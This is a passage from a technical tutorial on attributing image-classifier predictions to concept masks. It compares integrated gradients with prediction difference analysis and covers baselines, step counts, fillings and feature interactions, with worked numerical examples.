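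Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline with an output near zero, and suggest a black image for object recognition. A chosen baseline may not meet this condition, so its output is worth checking. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) found that their network confidently predicted some class for most of the baseline images they tried. They wanted a baseline that removes information without being too unlike the network's training images, and none of the usual ones did both. They therefore optimise an image until the activations in the network's penultimate layer are zero. If the logit is a weighted sum of these activations plus a constant, the logit for this baseline equals the constant, so IG would divide up exactly the part of the logit that depends on the picture. However, they designed the baseline for tests that delete or insert pixels, not for IG.

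Sturmfels and colleagues compared several alternative baselines. A blurred copy of the picture is an intuitive way to remove information, but it gives more relevance to fine detail, because blurring hardly changes pixels that resemble their neighbours. The image furthest from the picture in colour differs from it at every pixel, but still contains much of its information, so it represents absence poorly. Random noise can match some pixels by chance. Averaging over many noise images reduces this problem, as does expected gradients, a variant of IG that averages over baselines drawn from the training images.

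On 1,000 images, Sturmfels and colleagues removed the highest-scoring pixels and measured how fast the logit fell. Training images and uniform noise did better than most other baselines, but the blurred baseline did equally well when pixels were removed by blurring. A baseline's result therefore depends partly on how closely it resembles the removal method, and Sturmfels and colleagues do not say which baseline is best. Expected gradients also needs more samples before its scores settle. A more serious problem for concept work is that expected gradients often overestimates irrelevant background, according to *Local Path Integration for Attribution* (2023). This could raise the scores of concepts such as street and buildings. *Enhancing Visual Feature Attribution via Weighted Integrated Gradients* (2025) weights each baseline based on a fitness score instead of weighting them all equally.

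Kapishnikov and colleagues use two baselines, one black and one white. They argue that this gives every pixel an equal chance of getting attribution, because a pixel's distances to black and white always add up to 1. This argument holds for the distances but not for signed scores, which can cancel. A mid-grey pixel with a slope of 2 along both paths scores 1 against black and −1 against white, which average to 0. If the output is linear, averaging over any set of baselines gives the same scores as using their mean image, so extra baselines help only where the slopes differ between the paths.

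It is therefore better to calculate the mask scores separately for several baselines, such as the dataset mean, black, white and a blurred copy, and to compare them before averaging. If livery comes first with all four, its top rank doesn't depend on which of them is used. If street moves from fourth place to second between baselines, the user should report that along with the ranking.

### How many steps

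Too few steps make the scores inaccurate. The completeness gap, which is the difference between the sum of all the approximate scores and $f(x) - f(x')$, can reveal this. In the four-input example with baseline 0, the approximation gives inputs 2 and 3 a score of $(m+1)/(2m)$ each, while the exact score is 0.5. With 4 steps, each gets 0.625 and the total is 2.25, a gap of 0.25, or 12.5%. The gap falls to 2.5% with 20 steps and 0.25% with 200. The error for a single mask can be larger than the error in the total. With 4 steps, mask B scores −0.375 instead of −0.5, an error of 25%.

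Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum of the attributions within 5% of the difference between the logit for the image and the logit at the baseline. They advise users to check the sum and add steps if necessary. Vielhaben and colleagues used 200 steps, and Sturmfels and colleagues used 500. A gap of 5% may be fine for high-scoring concepts but too large for low-scoring ones. If the logit for police van is 20 above its value at the baseline, a 5% gap is 1.0, which is twice the street's score of 0.5.

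*Riemann Sum Optimization for Accurate Integrated Gradients Computation* (2024) derives an approximate upper bound on the error. For each step, it multiplies the rate at which the slope changes by the square of the step's length, then adds the products and halves the total. With equal steps, doubling their number roughly halves this bound. With a fixed number of steps, the bound is smaller if they are closer together where the slope changes fastest. In Sturmfels and colleagues' example, the large gradients occurred near the baseline, so most of the steps would belong there.

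Mask scores can be inaccurate even when the gap is small. *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) proves that the gap equals the sum of the scores' integration errors, so errors with opposite signs can cancel. For $f = x_1 x_2 - x_3 x_4$, with all inputs 1 and a baseline of 0, a single step gives scores of 1, 1, −1 and −1. They add up to the correct total of 0, so the gap is zero. But the exact scores are half as large, so a mask over inputs 1 and 2 gets 2 instead of 1.

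*Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026) shows a similar pattern in real networks, using the same kind of integration to divide an output among 16,384 pathways. On 1,012 images, the gap was below 1% of the output difference from 8 steps upwards, although the contributions of single pathways were still changing at the lowest step counts. For the vast majority of images, the top pathways at 64 steps overlapped by more than 0.9 with those at 512 steps. The total over a mask may settle sooner than a single pathway's contribution because it sums many pixels, but the gap alone can't confirm this.

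A more direct check is to double the number of steps and see whether the scores change. *GNN-VIEW* (2026), which applies IG to graph-based models of the Earth system, reports the correlation between the scores at $m$ and $2m$ steps as well as the completeness gap. For concepts, the user can compare the mask scores at, say, 200 and 400 steps, and keep doubling until the changes are small compared with the differences between the concepts' scores.

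Percentages also become unreliable when the picture and the baseline have nearly the same output. A gap of 0.05 is 0.5% of a difference of 10 but 50% of a difference of 0.1. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) therefore sums the absolute gaps over all samples and divides by the sum of the absolute output differences, so that a few samples with near-zero differences cannot dominate the result.

### Noise along the path

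IG maps often look speckled even with enough steps, because slopes can vary sharply between pixels and along the line. Kapishnikov and colleagues demonstrate this with a function of two pixels whose output is 1 when both have the value 127 and varies randomly between 0 and 0.5 elsewhere. Near the peak, changing either pixel makes the output drop sharply, yet IG sometimes gave one of them a score of zero because the score depended on the function's behaviour far from the picture. The sum of the two scores was stable, since completeness fixes it.

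This supports adding scores over a region, but only if the region contains both pixels. If the mask's border runs between them, the mask score is as unreliable as a single pixel's score.

Speckle that varies independently from pixel to pixel matters less in a large mask. Suppose the colour values in a mask have an average score of 0.001 and their scores typically vary at random by 0.01. Over 2,500 values, the signal adds up to 2.5 and the noise to about 0.5, because the sum of random errors grows with the square root of their number. Over 100 values, signal and noise are both about 0.1. Scores for small concepts such as emergency lights are therefore noisier than scores for large ones such as livery. Errors that many pixels share, such as the effect of a grey baseline on grey tarmac, do not average out.

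Other researchers change the path to reduce the noise. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021) moves the least important features first, which left less noise outside the pot in its picture of a flower pot. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) adds the dominant structures of an image before the finer ones. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) describes other variants, including one that uses an image-generating model to keep the intermediate pictures close to the training data. *FRInGe* (2026) notes that much of this work uses paths that avoid places where the slopes are unstable or flat.

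These methods solve a problem that summing over a mask already reduces, but a new path can also shift credit between concepts, as when the score of mask A moved from 2.5 to 2 or 3. An adaptive path may also divide joint effects differently in each image, which makes a class average harder to interpret. The straight line remains a reasonable default for concept scores, and a second path is more useful as a check than as a replacement. *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026) lists dependence on the baseline as the most notable practical weakness of IG, and a smoother path to the same baseline does not remove that dependence.

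### Positive and negative pixels in one mask

*XRAI* is an early method that deliberately lets positive and negative attributions cancel within a region. It divides the image into segments at six levels of coarseness, widens each segment by five pixels to include its edges, and calculates IG with a black and a white baseline. It then builds a region by repeatedly adding the segment with the highest attribution per unit of area. In a picture of a balloon, *XRAI* left out areas with strong pixel scores because their positive and negative scores added up to almost zero. SSCCD fixes its mask first and then takes the plain sum of the attributions over it.

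To test this, Kapishnikov and colleagues blurred images, gradually sharpened the areas that each method ranked highest, and measured how quickly the probability of the original class recovered. For a ResNet50, *XRAI* scored 0.749, while ranking single pixels with the same two baselines scored 0.575, where higher scores mean faster recovery. This is good evidence that regional scores find useful areas, although sharpening connected patches may also help a classifier more than sharpening scattered pixels.

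Positive and negative scores should cancel when they come from the same computation. Many filters in a network respond to the difference between neighbouring pixels, as in $f = x_1 - x_2$. On a plain white surface where both pixels are 0.9, a black baseline gives scores of 0.9 and −0.9. These sum to 0, which is correct because there is no edge. If the second pixel is 0.2, the scores are 0.9 and −0.2, and their sum of 0.7 is the strength of the edge. Adding absolute values would wrongly give the plain surface a higher score (1.8) than the edge (1.1).

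Cancellation hides information when the mask contains two features that affect the output separately. Suppose the orange surface of a ball contributes 3.0 to the logit for "basketball", and a football club's crest printed on it contributes −2.8. The mask scores 0.2, about the same as a blank wall, although the classifier responds strongly to both features. *Predicting and Explaining Mobile UI Tappability with Vision Modeling and Saliency Analysis* (2022), which used *XRAI* to explain predictions of which parts of a phone screen people think they can tap, also warns that summarising by region may leave out important details. In SSCCD the risk is greatest for broad concepts, such as the one that joined the upper part of the van to the buildings behind it.

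A simple precaution is to report the positive and negative sums next to the net score:

$$R^{+}(M) = \sum_{i \in M} \max(\mathrm{IG}_i, 0), \qquad R^{-}(M) = \sum_{i \in M} \min(\mathrm{IG}_i, 0).$$

If the positive and negative sums are both small, the mask has little attribution of either sign. If both are large, the user still has to look at where the signs fall, because the plain white surface also has large positive and negative sums. If the signs alternate from pixel to pixel, they probably come from filters that compare neighbouring pixels, and the user should use the net score. If the positive scores fill one part of the mask and the negative scores another, the mask probably joins two features, and the user should split it and score the parts separately. Repeating this with another baseline is useful, since the sign of a pixel's score depends on whether the pixel is brighter or darker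 than the baseline. With a slope of 2, a pixel of brightness 0.3 scores 0.6 against a black baseline and −1.4 against a white one.

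## Removing a whole concept with prediction difference analysis

Prediction difference analysis (PDA) needs only the classifier's outputs for an image and for copies with a region replaced, so it doesn't require gradients. Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko introduced the idea in 2008 for classifiers in general. They measured a feature's relevance by how much the prediction changes when the feature's value is unknown.

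Few classifiers accept an input with a missing value, and training a neural network again without each feature would take far too long. Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko therefore also proposed trying out other values $v$ for feature $i$ and averaging the predictions, with each value weighted by its probability:

$$p(c \mid x_{\setminus i}) = \sum_{v} p(x_i = v \mid x_{\setminus i})\; p(c \mid x_{\setminus i},\, x_i = v).$$

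Here $c$ is the class and $x_{\setminus i}$ is all features except $i$. The weights are hard to estimate when there are many features, so each was approximated by the frequency of the value in the whole dataset, as if the features were independent. This is a poor approximation for images, where a pixel usually resembles its neighbours.

### Sliding a patch across the picture

Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions*, adapted the method to image classifiers. They removed square patches instead of single pixels and drew the replacement values from a distribution that depends on the surrounding pixels. With their usual settings, the procedure is:

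1. Take a patch of 10×10 pixels and a square of 14×14 pixels around it.
2. Draw ten fillings for the patch from a normal distribution, given the ring of pixels between the two squares.
3. Run the classifier on the ten altered pictures and average the probabilities of the class.
4. Compare this average with the probability for the original picture, and add the result to the running total of every pixel in the patch.
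5. Move the patch by one pixel and repeat until it has covered the whole picture. Then divide each pixel's total by the number of patches that contained it.

In a 224×224 image, the patch can occupy 46,225 positions, so trying ten fillings at each one takes 462,250 runs of the classifier. Zintgraf and colleagues needed 20 to 70 minutes per image, depending on the network.

Scores can be positive or negative. In a picture of a cockatoo, the features of the face had positive scores, while parts of the body had negative ones, meaning that the network assigned a higher probability to "cockatoo" without them. Zintgraf and colleagues think those parts were probably evidence for the network's second choice, "white wolf".

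### A concept mask in place of the patch

Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2021), in *PredDiff*, who are also the researchers behind SSCCD, base the method on conditional expectations and extend it to interactions between sets of features. For a concept mask $M$ and an output $f$, the score is the output for the image minus the expected output when samples conditioned on the rest of the image replace the masked region:

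$$\mathrm{PDA}_M(x) = f(x) - \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_{\setminus M}, X_M) \mid x_{\setminus M}\big] \approx f(x) - \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} f\big(x_{\setminus M},\, x_M^{(s)}\big).$$

The $x_M^{(s)}$ are $S$ fillings for the region. If the probability of "basketball" is 0.9 for the original picture and 0.8, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.4 for four copies without the ball, the average of the four is 0.6 and the ball scores $0.9 - 0.6 = 0.3$.

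A sliding patch never removes the whole ball. If the ball is 40 pixels across, a 10×10 patch hides at most 8% of it, and the classifier may still recognise it from the rest. All the patches can then have low scores even though the prediction depends on the ball. A mask removes the whole ball at once, so its score includes the effects that the pixels have only together. In the terms of *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (2024), it includes the full joint effect of the region. Masking also takes much less computation. Five concepts with ten fillings each take 50 runs of the classifier, plus one for the original picture.

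Seo, Oh and Oh (2018) had already replaced the patches with superpixels in *Regional Multi-scale Approach for Visually Pleasing Explanations of Deep Neural Networks*. In one picture, a Samoyed and another dog each happened to fill a single superpixel. Erasing the Samoyed lowered the score for "Samoyed" from 70.63% to 0.01%, whereas erasing the other dog or the grass had little effect. The full method divides the image at five levels, from 2 to 32 regions, and takes 62 runs and about 5 seconds. It sets negative differences to zero before averaging the levels, but for concept scores it is better to keep the sign, because the cockatoo's body would otherwise be indistinguishable from an irrelevant background.

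### Differences, ratios and odds

The effect of a removal can be expressed on several scales. With $p$ as the probability before the removal and $p'$ as the average probability after it, the plain difference is $p - p'$ and the log ratio is $\log_2 (p/p')$. Zintgraf and colleagues use the change in log-odds, which they call the weight of evidence:

$$\log_2 \frac{p}{1-p} - \log_2 \frac{p'}{1-p'}.$$

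| Probability before and after | Difference | Log ratio | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.58 bits | 2.58 bits |
| 0.99 and 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.14 bits | 3.46 bits |

The first removal gives the larger difference and log ratio, but the second gives the larger change in log-odds. In the first case the odds fall from 9 to 1.5, a factor of 6, and in the second they fall from 99 to 9, a factor of 11. The combined probability of the other classes rises fourfold in the first case, from 10% to 40%, and tenfold in the second, from 1% to 10%.

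Within one image, $p$ is the same for every concept and a lower $p'$ means a higher score on all three scales, so the scales rank the concepts in the same order. They can disagree only when a user compares or averages scores from several images.

Log-odds are very sensitive to small changes in probability near 0 and 1. The erased Samoyed has a difference of 0.71 and a change in log-odds of about 14.6 bits. If its score had fallen to 0.1% instead of 0.01%, the difference would still be 0.71, but the change in log-odds would be only 11.2 bits. At exactly 0 or 1 the log-odds are infinite. Zintgraf and colleagues avoid this by replacing $p$ with $(pN+1)/(N+K)$, where $N$ is the number of training images and $K$ the number of classes. With a million images and 1,000 classes, a probability of 1 becomes about 0.999, so log-odds can't exceed 10 bits. Two users who apply different corrections can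 therefore get different scores for confident predictions.

The order of the calculations also matters. Zintgraf and colleagues average the probabilities over the fillings and then convert the average to log-odds. If two fillings give probabilities of 0.99 and 0.50, the average is 0.745, which converts to log-odds of 1.55 bits. Converting each probability first and then averaging gives 3.31 bits.

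In ConEx, Elisha and colleagues use the relative drop, $1 - p'/p$, which is the plain difference divided by the original probability. They also add a tiny constant to the denominator to prevent division by zero. Without that constant, the relative drop ranks removals in the same order as the log ratio. The drop is 33% in the first row of the table and 9% in the second. A fall from 0.02 to 0.01 counts as 50%, more than either, and a rise from 0.1 to 0.5 counts as −400%. This does no harm in ConEx, which uses the drop only to weight the concepts of one image against each other. If the drop were averaged over a class, a few images with very low original probabilities could outweigh all the others.

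All of these measures also depend on the other classes. Zintgraf and colleagues show a picture whose three highest-scoring classes are different kinds of elephant. The heatmaps for the three logits look alike because mostly the same features support each class, but the heatmaps for the probabilities differ, especially at the ears. The logit is therefore the better default for ranking the concepts of one class, as it is with integrated gradients (IG). The user averages the logit over the fillings and subtracts this average from the original logit, so the scores are in the same units as IG scores.

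### Unknown or absent

For marginal sampling, Zintgraf and colleagues filled a region with patches from the same place in other images, ignoring the rest of the picture. For conditional sampling, they drew fillings that fit the surroundings. In their examples, conditional sampling concentrated the scores more on the object, while marginal sampling also gave high scores to pixels that are easy to predict from their neighbours, as in a picture of a saxophone. Under conditional sampling, a region gets a high score only if it matters to the class and is hard to predict from its surroundings.

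This second condition can greatly change a concept's score. Suppose a classifier gives a picture of a police van a class probability of 0.9 with livery and 0.5 with plain white panels. Given the rest of the van, with its lights and aerials, a good model of images would fill the gap with livery 70% of the time and with plain panels 30% of the time. The expected probability is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.78, so the livery scores 0.9 − 0.78 = 0.12. Under marginal sampling, the filling would contain livery perhaps 1% of the time. If every other filling has the same effect as plain panels, the expected probability is 0.504 and the score is about 0.40.

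In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) describe 26 explanation methods as different ways of removing features. They argue for conditional sampling because, they say, it is the only approach consistent with the standard axioms of probability. If the classifier's output is the probability of the class given the whole picture, averaging that output over conditional samples gives the probability given only the visible part. This argument is strong if the user wants to know how much the region adds to what its surroundings reveal, but weaker if the user wants to know whether the network relies on the livery. Livery would score zero even for a network that looked at nothing else, whenever the rest of the van made the livery certain.

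An inpainter, a generative model that fills gaps in pictures, can put the concept back. A good inpainter will often paint livery on a police van or a ball between a player's hands. The definition of PDA allows this, because the value of the region is unknown and livery is a plausible value. But the score then doesn't measure the effect of a van without livery. To measure that effect, the user has to reject fillings that contain the concept. This is easy to automate with SSCCD. The concept map is calculated again for the filled picture, and the draw is discarded if the concept still passes its threshold inside the gap. In the van example, this leaves only plain panels, and the score is 0.40. A user who does this should say so, because the score is no longer based on the conditional expectation.

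### What to put in the gap

Once the mask is drawn, the choice of imputation (the pixels that fill the region) affects a PDA score more than any other choice the user makes. The options range from a simple mean colour to inpainting (Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff, 2024, *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*). The *PredDiff* paper classes both covering a region and painting over it with a generative model as single-shot forms of the method, in which one filling replaces the average over many.

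Filling the removed region with a constant colour takes the least computation, and ConEx, by Elisha and colleagues, does this. It sets the input to zero wherever the concept map is above its own mean. Zero is black if the network receives plain brightness values, but it is the dataset's average colour if an earlier step subtracts that average. Some part of a map always lies above its mean unless all its values are equal, so even a faint trace of a concept produces a region to remove, whereas SSCCD's fixed threshold can leave the mask empty. Elisha and colleagues warn that filling with zeros or a colour creates artifacts at the borders. They avoid such fillings when they build their concept vectors for convolutional networks, but use one when they measure the drop.

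Filling a region with its mean colour often removes very little. Sokol and Flach (2020), in *Towards Faithful and Meaningful Interpretable Representations*, covered all segments but one in a picture that a network had classified as an Eskimo dog with 83% probability. Filling each covered segment with its own mean colour lowered the probability only to 77%, whereas filling them all with black lowered it to 9%. The mean colours left a coarse mosaic in which the dog was still recognisable.

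Sokol and Flach then tested eight ways of colouring the covered segments on 100 ImageNet pictures with an Inception v3 network: six fixed colours, a random colour for each segment, and each segment's mean colour. They divided every picture into between 5 and 40 segments, covered more and more of these in random order, and measured how much the probability of the original class changed. The mean colour changed it least, and its gap to the other colourings widened as the segments became smaller, because small segments are already nearly uniform. The fixed and random colours gave similar results. Sokol and Flach conclude that users should avoid the mean colour. That advice is sound for small or uniform regions, such as a wall or a patch of sky. The experiment doesn't show that black is a good fill colour, since a larger change may mean either that black hides more or that a mostly black picture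 confuses the network.

Covert and colleagues connect removal with John Stuart Mill's method of difference, which compares two cases that are alike in every circumstance but one. Removing a concept breaks this condition if it leaves a visible hole, because the pictures then differ in two ways. The problem is worst when the hole has the shape of the concept. If a mask follows the outline of a ball exactly, filling it with grey leaves a grey disc between the players' hands, and the classifier may still treat the disc as a ball. Sharp masks from a segmentation model leave a clearer silhouette than SSCCD's coarse ones, so they are affected more. Zintgraf's square patches rarely have this problem. The user can widen the mask or replace a whole rectangle, but this also removes some of the surroundings. For a ball 40 pixels across, the smallest square around it contains about 340 pixels that don't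 belong to the ball. Filling a region of the same shape in an unimportant part of the picture gives a rough estimate of the hole's own effect.

Blurring a region removes the sharp edges inside it but keeps colours and large shapes. A 5-pixel blur hides the lettering on a basketball shirt but not the shirt. To hide an object, the blur has to be about as wide as the object, which mixes in much of the surroundings.

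Neighbouring pixels give a filling that matches the surroundings. Seo and colleagues fit a normal distribution to the superpixels along the edge of the picture, which they assume are mostly background, and draw each pixel of the filling from it. This works well for a dog on grass but less well for a shirt, which is surrounded by skin and other shirts. Zintgraf's normal distribution captures how neighbouring pixels vary together, but its covariance matrix becomes too large for big masks. A 14×14 square has 588 colour values, so the matrix has about 346,000 entries. A mask of 5,000 pixels has 15,000 values, so the matrix would have 225 million.

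Samples from other images contain realistic texture, but they seldom fit their new surroundings. A patch of beach may end up in the middle of a van, for example. Generative inpainting usually looks the most natural, but it takes more computation and adds the inpainter's own biases, including a tendency to restore the concept.

### Pictures the classifier has never seen

Most of these fillings produce pictures unlike the training data, and a network's output for such pictures can be meaningless. Qiu, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI*, cite earlier work in which a classifier of handwritten digits classified an image of pure noise with 91% confidence. They don't consider inpainting a full solution, because a filling that looks plausible to a person may still lie outside the distribution of the training images.

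Their own remedy is to give each altered picture an inlier score between 0 and 1, based on how closely its features match those of the best-fitting class. A picture that matches as well as the original scores 1, and one that matches no better than an entirely grey image scores 0. They multiply the class probability by this score before building a heatmap. Applying this correction directly to the second term of PDA would make a concept look more important when the filling is unnatural. With an inlier score of 0.5, for example, a probability of 0.6 after removal becomes 0.3, and the drop from 0.9 doubles from 0.3 to 0.6. It is better to use the inlier scores as weights when averaging over several fillings, so that unnatural ones count for less. Even then, an ordinary picture of an empty street may get a low score because it fits none of the classes.

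*Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy* compares 40 ways of hiding regions, using a reliability score based on the classifier's confidence in the original class after the region is hidden. A filling that distorts the network's output lowers this confidence and counts as unreliable. But a filling that hides nothing counts as reliable, because the confidence stays high. The mosaic of the Eskimo dog, at 77%, would look far more reliable than the black version, at 9%. For PDA, the score is therefore best read together with a check that the concept has actually been removed.

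### Five fillings for flood maps

In *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI*, Schlegel and Hänsch (2026) studied how the filling affects explanations of a U-Net that finds flood water in satellite radar images by assigning each pixel a probability of water. The dataset had about 450 hand-labelled images from eleven floods. After excluding very cloudy images, they evaluated the explanations on 44 test images. They replaced one region at a time, either a square with sides of 8, 32 or 128 pixels or a superpixel of similar size. They scored each region by the average drop in the probability of water over the area under study, such as the predicted water, excluding the replaced region itself.

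Schlegel and Hänsch compared five fillings: the lowest value in the image channel, the mean of the background, a single value drawn from the neighbourhood, a patch from another image, and the region's own pixels in random order. The lowest value was a poor choice because water appears dark in radar images, so filling dry land with the darkest value creates something like a new lake. This disturbed the prediction, and the land got high positive scores in every type of scene. When they deleted regions in order of these scores, the overlap between predicted and labelled water stayed close to 0.8 at first. In four of their five groups of images, it began to fall sharply only after they had deleted between 60% and 95% of the regions.

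With the background mean, the scores changed sign from one group to another. The two groups with the most water both had large bodies of it, but water counted against the prediction in one group and supported it in the other, where the background counted against the prediction. Where water ranked first, deleting the top 30% of regions cut the overlap to about 0.3 in one group, and deleting only the top 10% did so in another. Where land ranked first, the overlap fell slowly until the deletion reached the water, so the network evidently relied on water in those images too, although the scores did not show this.

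Filling with values from the neighbourhood or patches from other images gave much the same maps as filling with the background mean. Schlegel and Hänsch attribute this similarity to the data, since most of the pixels are background and most random draws are therefore background too. Shuffling the pixels highlighted the shorelines instead, because it destroys boundaries but keeps the brightness values. No single filling method was consistently the most faithful.

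The largest square regions, each covering a sixteenth of the image, also scored higher than the smallest, which each covered about 1/4,000 of it. Large squares often contained both water and land, so their scores could not be attributed to either.

These results probably overstate the problem for ordinary photographs. The network has only two classes, so almost any filling resembles one of them, and in early trials it classified even random noise as water. A classifier with 1,000 classes can spread its probability over more of them when no class fits. The study still gives good reason to calculate concept scores with at least two different kinds of filling, such as a constant colour and an inpainter, and to count fillings that all amount to background as one kind.

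### How many fillings to draw

Zintgraf and colleagues used ten draws because more made no significant difference. But every pixel away from the border lies in 100 of their overlapping patches, so up to 1,000 altered pictures contribute to its score. With ten draws, a concept mask's score depends on only ten pictures. In the police van example, where the probability is 0.9 for the 70% of fillings that contain livery and 0.5 for the rest, the average of ten draws has a standard error of 0.06, half the livery's true score of 0.12. About once in 35 attempts, all ten fillings will contain livery and the score will be 0.

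With 400 draws the standard error falls to 0.009. Five concepts then take 2,001 runs, still less than 1% of the runs the sliding patch needs. But more draws don't correct a biased inpainter. If it paints livery 90% of the time instead of 70%, the score settles at 0.04.

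## Why pixel sums and region removal give different numbers

The sum of integrated gradients (IG) over a mask can differ from the prediction difference analysis (PDA) score of the same mask, even when both methods explain the logit and use the same pixel values to represent absence. They differ because of interactions, the parts of the output that depend jointly on two or more pixels or regions. PDA removes a region along with every interaction involving it, whereas IG divides each interaction among the pixels involved.

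### Needed together or interchangeable

Suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ represent two concepts, such as a ball and a hoop, with 1 for present and 0 for absent. If the classifier computes $f = x_1 x_2$, its output is 1 only when both are present. For an image with both, IG with a baseline of 0 gives each concept 0.5. Removing either concept or both lowers the output from 1 to 0, so the removal score is 1 in each case.

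The function $f = x_1 + x_2 - x_1 x_2$ is 1 if at least one concept is present, so the concepts duplicate each other, like the livery and lights in the invented police van picture. The slope for each input along the straight line is $1 - \alpha$, which averages 0.5, so IG again gives each concept 0.5. Removing one concept doesn't change the output, but removing both lowers it by 1. The table also includes a function without interaction and the effect of adding one concept to a picture that has neither.

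| Output | IG, each concept | Removing one | Removing both | One on its own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1 + x_2$ (independent) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| $x_1 x_2$ (needed together) | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| $x_1 + x_2 - x_1 x_2$ (duplicates) | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose that removing two concepts from an image lowers the classifier's output by 1. IG gives the concepts the same scores whether the classifier needs both or either one is enough. Region removal distinguishes these cases, because removing one concept lowers the output by 1 if both are needed and by 0 if either is enough. But its two scores then add up to 2 or 0, not to the total change of 1.

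For any two concepts A and B that together make up the difference between the picture $x$ and the baseline $x'$, let $m_A$ and $m_B$ be the effects of each on its own, and $m_{AB}$ the interaction:

$$f(x) - f(x') = m_A + m_B + m_{AB}.$$

The removal score for A is $m_A + m_{AB}$. The IG sum over A is $m_A + w\,m_{AB}$, where $w$ is the share of the interaction that the path assigns to A, and B gets the rest. The two scores for A differ by $(1-w)\,m_{AB}$. Adding the removal scores of A and B counts the interaction twice, so the total is too high if $m_{AB}$ is positive (1 for the product) and too low if it is negative (−1 for the duplicates). Interactions between pixels in the same mask don't make IG and removal differ, because IG assigns all of their credit to pixels in that mask.

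Interactions between pixels do matter if the user removes pixels one at a time. As with small sliding patches, the scores for the single pixels of a ball might add up to almost nothing, even if covering the whole ball lowers the logit by 3. For a product of three pixels, the sum is too high instead, because each single removal scores 1, which adds up to 3, while removing all three together also scores 1. A user therefore can't get a concept's removal score by summing an existing PDA heatmap over the mask, and has to run the classifier on the image with the whole region removed.

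IG doesn't always split duplicates evenly. With $f = \max(x_1, x_2)$ at the point (1, 0.9) and a baseline of 0, the first input is larger all along the straight path from the baseline, so it gets a score of 1 and the second gets 0. Removing the first input would lower the output by only 0.1. At (1, 1) the inputs are tied along the whole path, and *Distributing Synergy Functions* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) points out that IG is undefined there. Software still returns scores, but they depend on how it breaks the tie. VGG16 takes maxima in its pooling layers, so two nearly equal pieces of evidence could get very different IG scores.

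### How IG can favour large concepts

Suppose the output is $f = x_1 x_2 x_3 x_4$, with all inputs equal to 1 and a baseline of 0. Concept A covers the first three pixels and concept B the fourth. The slope for each pixel is $\alpha^3$, so each scores

$$\int_0^1 \alpha^3\, d\alpha = \frac{1}{4}.$$

The IG sum is 0.75 for concept A and 0.25 for concept B, although neither has any effect without the other. Removing either concept gives a score of 1. A Shapley value, which averages a region's contribution over every order of adding the regions, gives each concept 0.5. For a product of $n$ pixels with $k$ in the mask, the IG sum is $k/n$, the region's removal score is 1, and the single-pixel removal scores sum to $k$.

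*A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (Deng, Zou and colleagues, 2021) derives the general rule by approximating the network with a polynomial. IG divides each product among its inputs in proportion to their exponents. For example, it gives two thirds of $x_1^2 x_2$ to $x_1$ and one third to $x_2$. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prove that, under certain continuity conditions, the way a gradient-based method divides such products determines its scores for every function that can be written as a power series.

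A concept's larger size raises its IG score only if its pixels bring more factors into the product. If the network first averages the three pixels of A, the output is $\tfrac{1}{3}(x_1 + x_2 + x_3)\,x_4$. Each term then contains one pixel from A and one from B, so both concepts get 0.5. Real networks combine averages with products and thresholds, so the size effect varies, and dividing every score by the mask's area could overcorrect it. Comparing removal scores is a more reliable check. If only two concepts are involved and their removal scores are equal, then $m_A = m_B$, and any difference between their IG scores comes from how the path divided the interaction.

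### A baseline that changes only the mask

The two methods agree exactly if the IG baseline differs from the picture only inside the mask. Outside it, $x_i - x'_i = 0$, so those pixels score zero. By completeness, the pixels inside the mask $M$ must account for the whole change in the output:

$$\sum_{i \in M} \mathrm{IG}_i(x) = f(x) - f(x_{\setminus M},\, x'_M).$$

The right-hand side is the PDA score with a single filling $x'_M$. In the four-pixel product, this baseline sets A to 0 and keeps B at 1. The slope for each pixel of A is then $\alpha^2$, which averages 1/3, so the three scores add up to 1, as with removal. The methods therefore differ because of how they treat the rest of the picture, not because one uses gradients. With an all-black baseline, the hoop fades together with the ball, but with this local baseline the hoop stays fully visible.

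The same holds for several fillings. If the user calculates IG once for each of $S$ fillings and averages the results, the sum over the mask is

$$\frac{1}{S} \sum_{s=1}^{S} \sum_{i \in M} \mathrm{IG}_i\big(x;\, x^{(s)}\big) = f(x) - \frac{1}{S} \sum_{s=1}^{S} f\big(x_{\setminus M},\, x_M^{(s)}\big),$$

where $x^{(s)}$ is the picture with filling $s$. This is the PDA estimate on the raw output scale, for logits as well as plain probabilities. It doesn't hold for log-odds when the user averages the probabilities before converting them, as Zintgraf and colleagues do. In the earlier example of two fillings with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.50, the IG sum would be about 1.8 bits lower than the PDA score. With a single filling, the two orders of calculation give the same result.

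IG with a local baseline divides a concept's removal score among its pixels, which PDA alone doesn't do. However, each concept then has its own baseline, so the scores of different concepts are no longer parts of a common total.

### Measuring the interaction

Blücher and colleagues extended PDA to measure interactions between regions directly. For two masks A and B, the joint effect is

$$J_{AB} = \mathrm{PDA}_{A \cup B} - \mathrm{PDA}_A - \mathrm{PDA}_B.$$

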